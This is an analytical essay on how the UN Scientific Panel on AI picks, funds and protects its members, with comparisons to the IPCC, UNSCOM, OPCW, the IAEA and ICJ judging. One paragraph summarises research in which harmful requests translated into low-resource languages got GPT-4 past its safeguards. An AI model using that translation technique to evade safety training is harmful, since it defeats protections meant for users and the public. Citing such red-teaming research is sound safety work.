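| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints all 40 members | Nominate and elect 10 of the 20 |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40 | Nominate, as others may, and vote on the list |
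| Third revision, June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names | The same |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same | Vote on the list |
| Final text, 26 August | The same | Nominate, and vote on the list |

The zero draft would have given experts more power than the advisers elected by governments, even though the advisers would have outnumbered them two to one. The experts would have overseen everything the Panel published, set its research areas and assigned people to working groups, while the advisers would only have had a contributing role, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy. The next draft came closer to a real division of power. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes an appointment committee with 10 members elected by states and 10 named by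 the Secretary-General, so neither half could have outvoted the other under a simple majority. The draft also gave governments a permanent plenary that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and provide input.

The June drafts dropped the committee and the plenary. Under them, the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to nominations from states and to "other nominations", which could have included nominations from universities or campaign groups. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights and technology organisation, still considered the process state-led that month and asked for a broader role for outsiders.

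The fourth revision left out nominations. The two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put it under a silence procedure, which meant the text would go forward unless a state objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. Talks evidently continued, because the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in August again directs the Secretary-General to consider nominations from states. It mentions no other nominations. The G77, which had pressed for "meaningful participation in nomination processes", joined the consensus.

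Under "due consideration", the Secretary-General can still reject a government's nominee, and no government has a reserved seat or a veto. This is closer to what the richer countries wanted than to what the G77 first asked for. But a state's backing gives a candidate an advantage that ordinary applicants lack, because whoever screens the applications knows the state would be pleased if the candidate were chosen and annoyed if not.

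### How 2,600 applicants became 40 names

The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* offered an unpaid position and asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field. More than 2,600 people applied, about 65 for each of the 40 seats. The ITU, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the candidates (Newsday, 2026). In early February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly exactly 40 names.

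The reviewers therefore made the most consequential choice before any government voted. Even if only one applicant in ten was fully qualified, they had 260 suitable people for 40 places. The resolution lists criteria including expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender, but does not rank them. A reviewer who preferred cautious experts, or experts acceptable to a powerful state, could have favoured them without breaking a rule. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be hard to detect because any list of 40 from such a large pool could look reasonable.

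The Assembly voted on 12 February. Appointments of this kind often go through without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 states voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not record a position.

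The American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Newsday reports two further complaints relevant to its membership: that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way" and that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies of this sort. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese, so the list itself does not show a tilt toward China. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the published call and the names of the three reviewing bodies do not explain why one qualified applicant was chosen over another. But the United States also said that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate, so a clearer procedure would probably not have won its vote.

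Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one of its members, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about him, saying that, according to the information available to Ukraine, he had close links with Russian state institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine is at war with Russia and would have had reason to object to almost any Russian nominee, but a reviewer can check whether a nominee holds a management post at a state bank.

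State employment alone cannot be the test of a member's independence, or the Panel would lose many of its academics. Vipin Kumar, one of its two American members, teaches at the University of Minnesota, a public university. It matters more whether the employer could punish a member for an unwelcome finding, and whether it would want to. A manager at a state-owned bank may have very little protection from a government that dislikes her conclusions, whereas a tenured professor has some.

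Ukraine could not act on its objection because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. Mexico's representative, who supported the list, pointed out that the vote concerned the list as a whole. A single vote prevents states from trading support for one another's candidates or removing critics one by one, but it also forces a state to either accept a member it distrusts or oppose the other 39. This gives most of the power to whoever writes the list. The Assembly could keep the single vote and still deal with a case like Ukraine's if a separate committee examined written objections to individual candidates before the list was final.

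### Control through the chair

The UN Panel's members elect their own two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. At the IPCC, governments elect the chair, and in 2002 they removed a chair whom an oil company had wanted replaced.

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist then at the World Bank, had chaired the IPCC since 1997 and spoke bluntly about the human causes of global warming. In February 2001, weeks after George W. Bush became president, Randy Randol of ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and released it in April 2002. By then the US government had decided not to back Watson for another term and was supporting Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. On 19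 April the member governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to Watson's 49, with 7 for a third candidate.

The memo proves that a company asked for Watson's removal, and the American government then did what the company wanted, but the request may not have caused the decision. The new administration was hostile to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and needed little persuading. The United States also could not remove Watson alone. Many developing countries had their own reason to vote for Pachauri, because the IPCC had never had a chair from a developing country.

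If the aim of changing the chair was to soften the IPCC's findings, it failed. In its 2001 report, under Watson, the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, by which it means a probability above 66 percent. In its 2007 report, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely", or above 90 percent. Hundreds of scientists write the IPCC's reports over six or seven years, and the chair cannot rewrite their chapters.

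A chair could matter more on the UN Panel, whose 40 members wrote their first report in under five months, than on a larger or slower panel. Oweke notes that the resolution does not settle the Panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports, but the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work them out themselves. The leaders of a new panel could therefore decide how many members must agree to a finding, or who drafts the summary, before anyone knows which side the rule will favour in a later dispute.

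Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, told the Assembly in June 2026 that the members had formed seven working groups and ranked the ones they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say, and anyone on the Panel could attend any group's meetings. A smaller editorial team, with at least one volunteer from each group, handled urgent decisions in meetings open to all members. Under this arrangement, a government that won over a co-chair would still have to get a distorted passage past many colleagues who could see it being drafted. However, the members chose this arrangement, and later members could choose a different one.

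Some critics think the leading members shaped the report anyway. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of systems already in use, which matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They object that the Panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether this emphasis reflects considered judgement or just who was on the Panel. They do not doubt those members' integrity.

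Governments also openly try to influence which topics the Panel covers. On the day of the appointments, China's representative urged the Panel to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a "core issue". At the June briefing, the EU (2026) proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs, from the labour market to malicious use by non-state actors. The Panel can ignore such requests, but its members will know that the governments making them also decide whether the Panel continues. Bengio asked for money for more in-person meetings at the same briefing.

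### Who employs the staff

Secretariat staff do not vote, but busy members rely on whoever prepares their papers. Bengio told the Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week on top of their regular jobs.

The zero draft named three bodies to support the panel: the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is part of the UN's central administration. The second revision removed all three names, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), and the final text refers only to using capacities from across the UN system. Oweke says that governments did not want to hand the secretariat to the technology office. He writes that UN bodies with overlapping responsibilities for AI compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that they lobby governments or interpret rules to suit themselves. The states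 wanted the UN to handle logistics and leave the content and working methods to the experts.

The technology office still ended up at the centre of the secretariat. In February 2026 Guterres announced that staff would come from the same three bodies and that his envoy Amandeep Gill, who heads the office, would coordinate them, according to the UN transcript of his press conference. Tucker and colleagues place the secretariat within the office. The Global Dialogue draws on the same three bodies, but with the ITU and UNESCO coordinating. The vague wording let governments avoid a public fight and left the decision to the Secretary-General.

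Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and the office because the office has a policy mandate. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) also raises concerns about the office's reliance on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms. The three bodies that screened the applicants now supply the people who assist the Panel's members, so an official could have promoted a preferred view of AI both in selecting members and in assisting them. No published evidence shows an official doing so. Giving the two jobs to different bodies would remove the suspicion at little cost.

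Weapons inspections in Iraq showed the damage that borrowed staff can do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Only a few governments had experts on such weapons, so UNSCOM relied on staff whom those governments lent and continued to pay. In 1999 Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence services had used UNSCOM's operations as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The equipment that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras also contained hidden antennas. The United States' interest in Iraq's armed forces and government went beyond UNSCOM's task of finding and destroying banned weapons.

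The spying gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies, and so weakened trust in all of UNSCOM's findings, even the correct ones. The inspectors had, for example, uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Resolution 1284 made its staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, writes in his memoir *Disarming Iraq* (2004) that he accepted intelligence from governments but would not trade information in return.

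UNMOVIC soon came under pressure from the United States, the most powerful member of the Security Council. In February 2003 Blix told the Council that his inspectors had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions, and he did not endorse the American case that Iraq was hiding stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded the next month, and the survey group they sent to search the country found no stockpiles either. This one success does not prove that the employment rule kept UNMOVIC independent, since Blix's stubbornness may have mattered as much. But it does show that a body can stay independent while governments supply it with information, provided that they do not also employ its staff.

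An AI panel that wanted to run its own tests would face the difficulty UNSCOM originally had, because many of the people with the right skills would come from national institutes such as Britain's. Borrowing them would be quick and cheap. Giving them UN contracts for a few years would cost more, and some might refuse without a guarantee of getting their old jobs back. Contracts would also only reduce the problem, because these staff would still expect to return to a government employer one day.

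### Renewal, dismissal and the right to refuse

The UN Panel's members serve until 11 February 2029. The resolution has no rules on reappointment, removal or filling vacant seats. Without a rule on reappointment, members must guess whether a finding that offends a government will prevent them from serving a second term. Limiting members to one term would remove this uncertainty, but the Panel would lose its experienced members every three years.

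Governments have more direct power over the Panel as a whole, because the Assembly can decide whether to continue it. Early drafts made a review compulsory, the G77 wanted none, and the final text leaves it optional. The session that may conduct the review opens in September 2027, about halfway through the first members' term, so states could decide the Panel's future while those members are still writing. If a majority disliked a finding, it could end the Panel without accusing anyone of misconduct.

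Governments have also dismissed individuals, which is more visible. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans them. In 2000 the member states unanimously reappointed him for a term lasting until 2005. In early 2002 the United States accused him of poor management and demanded that he leave. Bustani said the United States wanted him out because he had been encouraging Iraq to join the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was making its case for war.

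On 22 April 2002, three days after Watson lost his post, a special conference of the member states ended Bustani's appointment by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so it passed with 87 percent even though fewer than half of the 98 states taking part voted for it. Governments that disliked the campaign but did not want a quarrel with the United States could abstain, which lowered the number of votes the United States needed.

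Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In Judgment No. 2232, of July 2003, the tribunal ruled in his favour and awarded him pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure only if the states that appointed the head cannot end the term whenever they like. The tribunal held that states could dismiss a director for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

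The judgment came 15 months after the vote, when Bustani already had a successor and the war in Iraq had begun. If governments dismissed the chair of an AI panel a week before a vote on a halt, compensation the following year would come too late to affect that vote. A chair would need a rule that keeps them in office until the hearing is over. Members of the UN Panel may have even less protection than Bustani did, because they are unpaid experts and an employment tribunal might well refuse to hear their case.

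An assessed state can sometimes reject individual experts without winning a vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the model agreement it published in 1972, a state may object to an inspector when the Agency proposes them or at any time afterwards, and the Agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the board of governors.

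In September 2023, after Western governments criticised Iran at a board meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran used its right to reject individual inspectors against several at once. The director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had in effect removed about a third of the Agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, including experts on uranium enrichment. He acknowledged that Iran's agreement with the Agency formally allowed this, but condemned the move as disproportionate and unprecedented. Without bribing or threatening anyone, Iran had removed the inspectors who knew most about its enrichment plants, while others remained in the country.

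States have some good reasons to insist on a right to refuse inspectors. After UNSCOM, a government could reasonably worry that a foreign inspector might also work for an intelligence service. The chemical weapons treaty therefore keeps the right but limits it. A state can strike names from the list of inspectors in advance, but it cannot ask to have anyone removed from the team once it has received notice of an inspection. An AI panel that sends testers into laboratories could adopt the same rule. It could also cap the number of refusals and publish them. If a state rejected only specialists in cyberattacks, the published refusals would give some indication of what it feared they would find.

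### Drawing members by lot

Choosing members by lottery would take away some of this influence. A neutral body would first decide which candidates are qualified, and a public draw would then fill the seats from that pool. Nobody could promise a seat to a friend or keep a critic out of the final selection.

Imagine a pool of 60 qualified candidates, of whom 18 lean toward one party, such as a government that wants no halt. A draw fills 15 seats. On average 4.5 of them go to the 18, but an unlucky draw can give them many more. The chance that exactly k of the 18 win a seat is

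C(18, k) × C(42, 15 − k) / C(60, 15),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. To find the chance of at least six, one adds up the results for every k from 6 to 15.

Whether six members can block a finding depends on the voting rule. If a finding needs 10 of the 15 votes, six can block it because only nine others remain. The draw produces at least six about 25 percent of the time. If a finding needs 8 votes, blocking it takes eight members, which happens about 3 percent of the time. The table also covers a stricter rule and the risk that the same members could pass a false finding on their own. It assumes that the 18 always vote together, that everyone else votes for the truth, and that nobody abstains.

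| Votes needed for a finding | Members needed to block it | Chance that the draw lets the party block a true finding | Chance that it lets the party pass a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 8 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 of 15 | 6 | 25% | 0.08% |
| 12 of 15 | 4 | 74% | less than 0.001% |

A higher threshold protects against false findings but makes true ones much easier to block. Raising it from 8 votes to 10 cuts the risk of a false alarm from about 1 in 36 to about 1 in 1,300, but increases the risk of a blocked warning to 1 in 4. Governments would have to decide which mistake they would rather risk. They might require 8 votes to order a short pause and new tests, and 10 for a long halt.

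The draw is less open to capture than appointment by an interested party. A government that controlled the appointments could fill all 15 seats with qualified people from among its 18 friends. But the result of an unlucky draw lasts for a whole term. Over three terms, with a fresh draw from the same pool each time, the chance that at least one panel contains a blocking group of six rises to about 58 percent. Real experts also seldom divide into loyalists and truth-tellers. A pure draw may also leave the panel without anyone who understands, say, computer security. To avoid that, the organisers could draw separately within each field, though smaller pools are easier to influence.

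The draw also doesn't stop a government from manipulating the shortlist. If the interested government persuaded the body that certifies the candidates to reject 12 of the other 42 as unqualified, the pool would shrink to 48 but still include the same 18 friends. The chance of a blocking group of six would then rise from 25 to 53 percent, even though the draw itself was fair. A right to refuse individual candidates, like the one Iran used, would have the same effect.

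## Does geographic balance keep a panel independent?

The UN tries to stop any one government from controlling its Panel by spreading the seats around the world. People may want geographic balance to prevent one country from dominating, to make governments everywhere accept the findings, or to bring in knowledge that experts from a few rich countries lack. One appointment can serve some of these aims but not others. If a Kenyan who has spent her career in California joins a panel, she takes a seat that an American might have had, and Kenya's government may be pleased, but she may know little about how Kenyans use AI.

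Knowledge of conditions elsewhere can matter even for a narrow technical question. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave usable help with 79 percent of the requests in at least one of these languages, against about 1 percent in English. A panel that tested only in English at the time would have overrated the model's safeguards, though developers have since had three years to fix this weakness. The researchers had to think of testing these languages, but they did not need to speak them because they used an automatic translation service.

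### Who holds the UN Panel's seats

The UN General Assembly's founding resolution allows no more than two members to share a nationality and no more than two to share an affiliation, such as a university or company. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) capped only nationality, so negotiators added the affiliation limit late in the talks. The resolution also bars UN employees and calls for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. It does not reserve seats for any region.

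The table counts the 40 people listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* by the regional groups the UN uses for its elections. The "others" in the Western group include the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

| Regional group | UN member states | Share of states | Panel members | Share of Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 8 | 20% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | 10 | 25% |
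| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | 3 | 7.5% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 4 | 10% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15% | 15 | 37.5% |

The Western group has 15 seats, but would have six if seats were divided by number of states. Still, no single country comes close to dominating the panel. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members, according to IISD's (2026) list of nationalities.

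The Panel is less geographically balanced when its members are counted by employer rather than nationality. Only two of the 40 are American, but at least 11, including those two, hold a post at an American university or an American-owned company. Professors from Senegal, Latvia, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis teach in the United States, and the Panel's Filipino co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a professor at Columbia University. The Italian member is chief scientist at Salesforce and teaches at Stanford. A German member works at Meta, a French member at Google DeepMind and an Ethiopian member at Microsoft.

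Four of the eight African members hold professorships in Europe or North America, and a fifth leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. They may still know African conditions well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But their pay, colleagues and research grants may come from outside the country they are listed under.

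The affiliation cap, which allows two members per employer, deals with a small part of this problem. Princeton and ETH Zurich have both reached the limit. Princeton's two members are Senegalese and Latvian, so a cap on nationality alone would not have stopped more Princeton researchers of other nationalities from joining. But because the affiliation cap applies to each employer separately, five laboratories could still hold ten seats.

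### Do experts side with their own country?

The best evidence on nationality comes from the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. Its 15 permanent judges must all come from different countries. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint an ad hoc judge for its case, and that person need not be a citizen of the state.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, examined the Court's cases from 1946 to 2004. They used regressions to estimate how far each judge's vote for or against the state that brought the case depended on what the judge's country had in common with each side. Judges voted for their home state or the state that appointed them about 90 percent of the time. When their own state was not involved, they tended to favour countries about as rich as theirs, with some evidence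 that they also favoured countries with a similar culture or political system.

*An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) repeated the analysis on the 18 cases between 2005 and 2016 in which the Court voted on the substance of a dispute. Judges with no tie to either side cast 51 percent of their votes for the state that had brought the case. Of the 35 judges who came from one of the parties or were appointed by it, 31 voted for that party. The other four voted against it only when the Court was unanimous.

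In 17 of these cases, both sides had a judge. Ma and Guo's counts imply that in 13 of them, each judge sided with their own government. The judges had heard the same arguments, so the law alone can hardly explain the pattern.

The results for similar countries held up less well. Ma and Guo found no effect of wealth, and the effect of political system disappeared once they accounted for nationality. They claim strong evidence that judges favour states that share their language, but their figures are mixed. Judges sided with a same-language state 79 percent of the time when it was defending a case (11 of 14 votes), but only 44 percent of the time when it had brought one (7 of 16).

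Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, reached a different conclusion about alliances by a different method. He used the Court's divided votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale according to who voted with whom, then compared their positions with those of their home states in the UN General Assembly. The judges split mainly along the same pro-Western and anti-Western line as the states, so a judge's country may matter even in a case between two other countries.

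All of these studies rely on patterns in real votes, and governments choose their ad hoc judges partly because they expect sympathy. Since 33 of Ma and Guo's 35 judges were ad hoc, the 31 votes are evidence about the method of appointment as much as about nationality. An older count by Il Ro Suh, cited by Ma and Guo, separates the two kinds of judge. Between 1922 and 1967, ad hoc judges supported their governments about 91 percent of the time and permanent judges about 70 percent. Members of an international panel are more like permanent judges, because no single government can appoint them, so the 70 percent figure is the better guide. Even that figure comes from legal disputes that one state wins and another loses, whereas a panel has to establish what a model can do.

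Judges in winter sports are a closer match in one respect, because they are experts who score a performance. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz found that both ski jumping and figure skating judges gave athletes from their own country higher marks than other judges did. The other ski jumping judges compensated for this bias, while the other figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and form blocs. Olympic ski jumping judges were chosen centrally, and the more biased ones were less likely to be picked. National federations chose the skating judges and were more likely to send biased ones. The two sports had similar mixes of nationalities on their panels, so the difference probably had more to do with who appointed the judges than with where they came from.

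### How much a cap on nationality achieves

Home bias is less dangerous when few members are biased. In this example, a 40-member panel needs 21 votes to report that a threshold has been crossed, and the finding is true. An interested group votes against it, while each of the other members has an independent 70 percent chance of voting for it. The last column shows the chance that the group's votes defeat a finding that would have passed with its support.

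| Interested group | Members | Chance that it sinks the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nationals of one country, with the UN's cap | 2 | 1.5% |
| Nationals of one country, without a cap | 10 | 41% |
| A bloc as large as the Panel's Western group | 15 | 91% |

The cap almost removes the danger from one country acting alone, but does little against a bloc of allies, which Dyevre's results suggest is the more realistic worry. But regional groups do not always act together. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, the United States was the only member of the Western group to vote against it.

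The small figure for two nationals is also based on the assumption that members decide separately. *Motivations of individual judges and how they act as a group* points out that judges deliberate and form coalitions, so one committed national can move a court toward the result their country wants. A panel has the same weakness, especially if the two nationals of the laboratory's home country are the only members who have worked with models like the one being assessed.

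### Skill is not spread evenly

That situation is likely, because most frontier laboratories are American or Chinese and the specialists cluster around them. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the researchers it ranked in the top fifth, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. The conference covers the whole field, so experience with frontier models is probably even more concentrated. Citizens of these two countries hold 4 of the UN Panel's 40 seats.

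If the UN had chosen panel members on skill alone, more than half might have come from the countries whose laboratories most need assessing. It instead capped the number from each country, and Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger* warns that this may exclude world-class talent. How much that matters depends on the panel's work. A panel that reviews published research needs perhaps a handful of people who know frontier models intimately. If it had to run its own tests of cyberattacks, it might need 20, and a limit of two Americans would make them harder to recruit.

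The cap is less strict than it looks because it counts members by nationality rather than by where they work. MacroPolo found that 47 percent of the top researchers had taken their first degree in China, and many of them had since moved abroad. The UN can seat a Latvian from Princeton or an Iranian from Carnegie Mellon without using up an American place. Admitting people trained and employed in the United States adds to the Panel's expertise but weakens the cap's protection against American influence.

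Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested using separate bodies to meet the competing demands. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to a council, with three or four seats reserved for each region (15 to 20 in total) and the rest open to any state. By convention, the council would always include the leading AI countries, since leaving them out would damage the panel's credibility. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft the main report, and four working groups would cover different topics. Morse and colleagues expect the working groups to allow a better regional balance because the topics need different skills.

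Of these groups, only the one on capabilities and risks would matter much for a capability trigger. A panel could balance its total membership by filling the development group with Africans and Latin Americans and leaving the capabilities group to Americans, Britons and Chinese. Governments could also edit the findings through the council, since two-thirds of its members could change the report's wording. With 40 states voting, 27 could remove an unwelcome sentence. A state that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote, which seems a better outlet for disagreement than changing the text because readers would still see what the experts wrote.

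### What balance changed at the IPCC

The IPCC has worked on geographic balance for much longer. Each of its three working groups has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Developing countries and economies in transition supplied 37 percent of the experts for its fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014. Their share rose to 44 percent for the sixth and 51 percent for the seventh, whose authors the IPCC selected in 2025.

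Appointing co-chairs from different countries leaves a working group with a leader if one co-chair's government turns hostile. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of the IPCC working group on cutting emissions, from attending an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou. The group still had its other co-chair, Joy Jacqueline Pereira of Malaysia.

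The change in nationalities did not bring an equal change in background. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), Esteve Corbera and colleagues traced the careers of the fifth assessment's authors on the same subject. They found that American and British institutions dominated the authors' training, and that a small set of authors regularly wrote papers together. A Brazilian and an Indian with doctorates from the same British department could each improve the regional balance while sharing most of their assumptions.

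Local authors do not always catch local errors either. The IPCC's 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. The scientists who coordinated the chapter came from the Philippines, Japan, India and China. In a 2009 paper for India's environment ministry, the Indian geologist V. K. Raina challenged the view that the glaciers were retreating rapidly. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, also Indian, called the paper "voodoo science". The IPCC did not admit the error until January 2010. In a review that year, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, advised the IPCC to keep recruiting local experts for its regional chapters but to add outsiders who could make an essential contribution.

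The glacier case shows the limits of balance but also supports it, because someone with local knowledge did contradict the claim. Varied membership helps most when members' mistakes have different causes. Suppose people trained in one research tradition have an even chance of missing a flaw in a test, and either all catch it or all miss it. Twenty members from that tradition will miss it half the time, just as one would. If the panel also includes people from a second tradition, with an independent even chance of missing the flaw, the risk that nobody notices falls to a quarter. Whoever notices must then persuade the rest, which Raina could not do for months.

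### Quotas and the trade in seats

Geographic balance could also make governments more willing to accept a halt. Brazil or Indonesia, for example, would be hard to persuade if the case for a halt rested on the judgment of 15 experts from two countries. But whether a halt works depends more on the laboratories' home governments, and giving them seats on a panel does not guarantee their support, as the American vote against the UN Panel showed.

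Fixed regional quotas can also encourage vote trading. In many UN elections, a regional group agrees in advance to put forward exactly as many candidates as it has seats, a practice called a clean slate. This leaves the Assembly with no choice, so the real selection happens within the group, where a state can win a seat by promising support for something unrelated, such as another country's bid for the Security Council. A capable government could gain allies on a panel through such deals without nominating any of its own citizens. The UN's combination of caps and a central list makes these deals harder than reserved seats would, because no group controls a fixed share of the seats.

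The pairing rule is less useful against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. China usually counts as a developing country at the UN, so the Panel could satisfy the rule by electing an American and a Chinese co-chair. The two might check each other if their governments were at odds, but if both governments wanted to avoid a halt, both co-chairs would have reason to slow the Panel's work.

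### Keeping nationals off their own country's case

The World Trade Organization (WTO) takes the opposite approach to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 8 of its dispute rules, citizens of the disputing countries, or of countries that join the case as third parties, may not sit on the panel, which normally has three members, unless the disputing parties agree otherwise. If the EU is a party, the rule covers citizens of every EU state. A developing country in a dispute with a developed one can insist on at least one panellist from a developing country. The United States and the EU take part in so many cases that panellists have often come from smaller trading nations such as New Zealand and Switzerland.

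On the UN Panel, the WTO's nationality rule would exclude some of the wrong people. If the question were whether an American laboratory's model had crossed a threshold, the two American members, both professors at state universities, would have to step aside. The members who work for Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft would stay, because none of them is listed as American. For a French laboratory's model, the WTO's rule for the EU would remove ten members, a quarter of the Panel, including several with no obvious link to France.

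The rule also works only when a case has identifiable parties. A finding about one model has them, but a finding that stops training worldwide affects every country with a laboratory, and barring all of their citizens would exclude many of the people with the relevant skills.

The founders of the International Court's predecessor kept national judges partly for their expertise. Lord Phillimore, who helped draft its statute in 1920, argued that they would help the court understand questions requiring "highly specialised knowledge". A panel could get most of that benefit by having experts from the laboratory's country explain the evidence, answer questions, and then leave before the others deliberate and vote.

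### Recognition by several jurisdictions

Governments could instead require that a finding be accepted by assessors from more than one country. Aviation shows why it matters whether those assessors do their own work. Regulators around the world largely relied on the American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. After the second fatal crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU's regulator did so a day later, and the United States followed a day after that. European regulators then carried out their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

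The number of approvals required for a halt has a large effect on how often it fails. Suppose three jurisdictions each assess a model that has crossed a threshold, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of hiding the result under pressure. If all three must confirm the crossing, the halt fails 49 percent of the time. If two are enough, it fails 10 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single assessor. If any one can trigger the halt, it fails less than 1 percent of the time, but one government could then stop its rivals with a false alarm.

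Two out of three therefore looks best in theory, provided that the jurisdictions are not close allies and do not copy each other's tests. It would work badly if one favourable assessment were enough to clear a model everywhere, since a developer would then go to the most lenient assessor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Between countries, the equivalent would be for the agreement to name the assessing jurisdictions in advance and let any of them reopen the assessment of a model that another had cleared.

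## Does it matter who pays for the assessment?

A developer that pays for its own audit can look for a lenient auditor. International panels do not charge the companies they assess, but whoever funds their staff, travel and meetings can threaten to stop.

### The UN Panel's donors

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel without giving it a budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates", and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily. The UN was short of money. When António Guterres presented the 40 names to the press in February 2026, a journalist asked how a UN that might run out of money in July, the month the Panel's first report was due, would support it. According to the UN transcript, Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" and that member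 states had to pay their dues.

On the last page of the Panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the secretariat thanks four donors for financial and in-kind contributions: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. It says the Panel could not have done its job without them. Two of the 21 people on the secretariat's staff list work on fundraising and logistics.

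The four donors include no AI laboratory and neither the American nor the Chinese government. Any of them could have donated, though. The resolution encourages private donors and does not exclude the companies whose models the Panel writes about. Panel members are unpaid, so a donor's leverage comes from funding the meetings and staff. In the three months before the report, the Panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Three drafting assistants from the United Nations University answered to the Panel on content, which was meant to protect the Panel's scientific independence. This arrangement also gives the officials who deal with donors less control over the text.

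The resolution calls for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", but the secretariat's acknowledgement lists only the donors' names. Tucker and colleagues complain that it omits the amounts, the split between money and help in kind, and any conditions. They say this is not evidence of capture, though they find it awkward that a body which warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. The amounts matter because readers can tell little about a donor's power from its name. If Spain provided 80 percent of the money, the Panel would struggle to survive without it, whereas losing a 5 percent contribution would have little effect.

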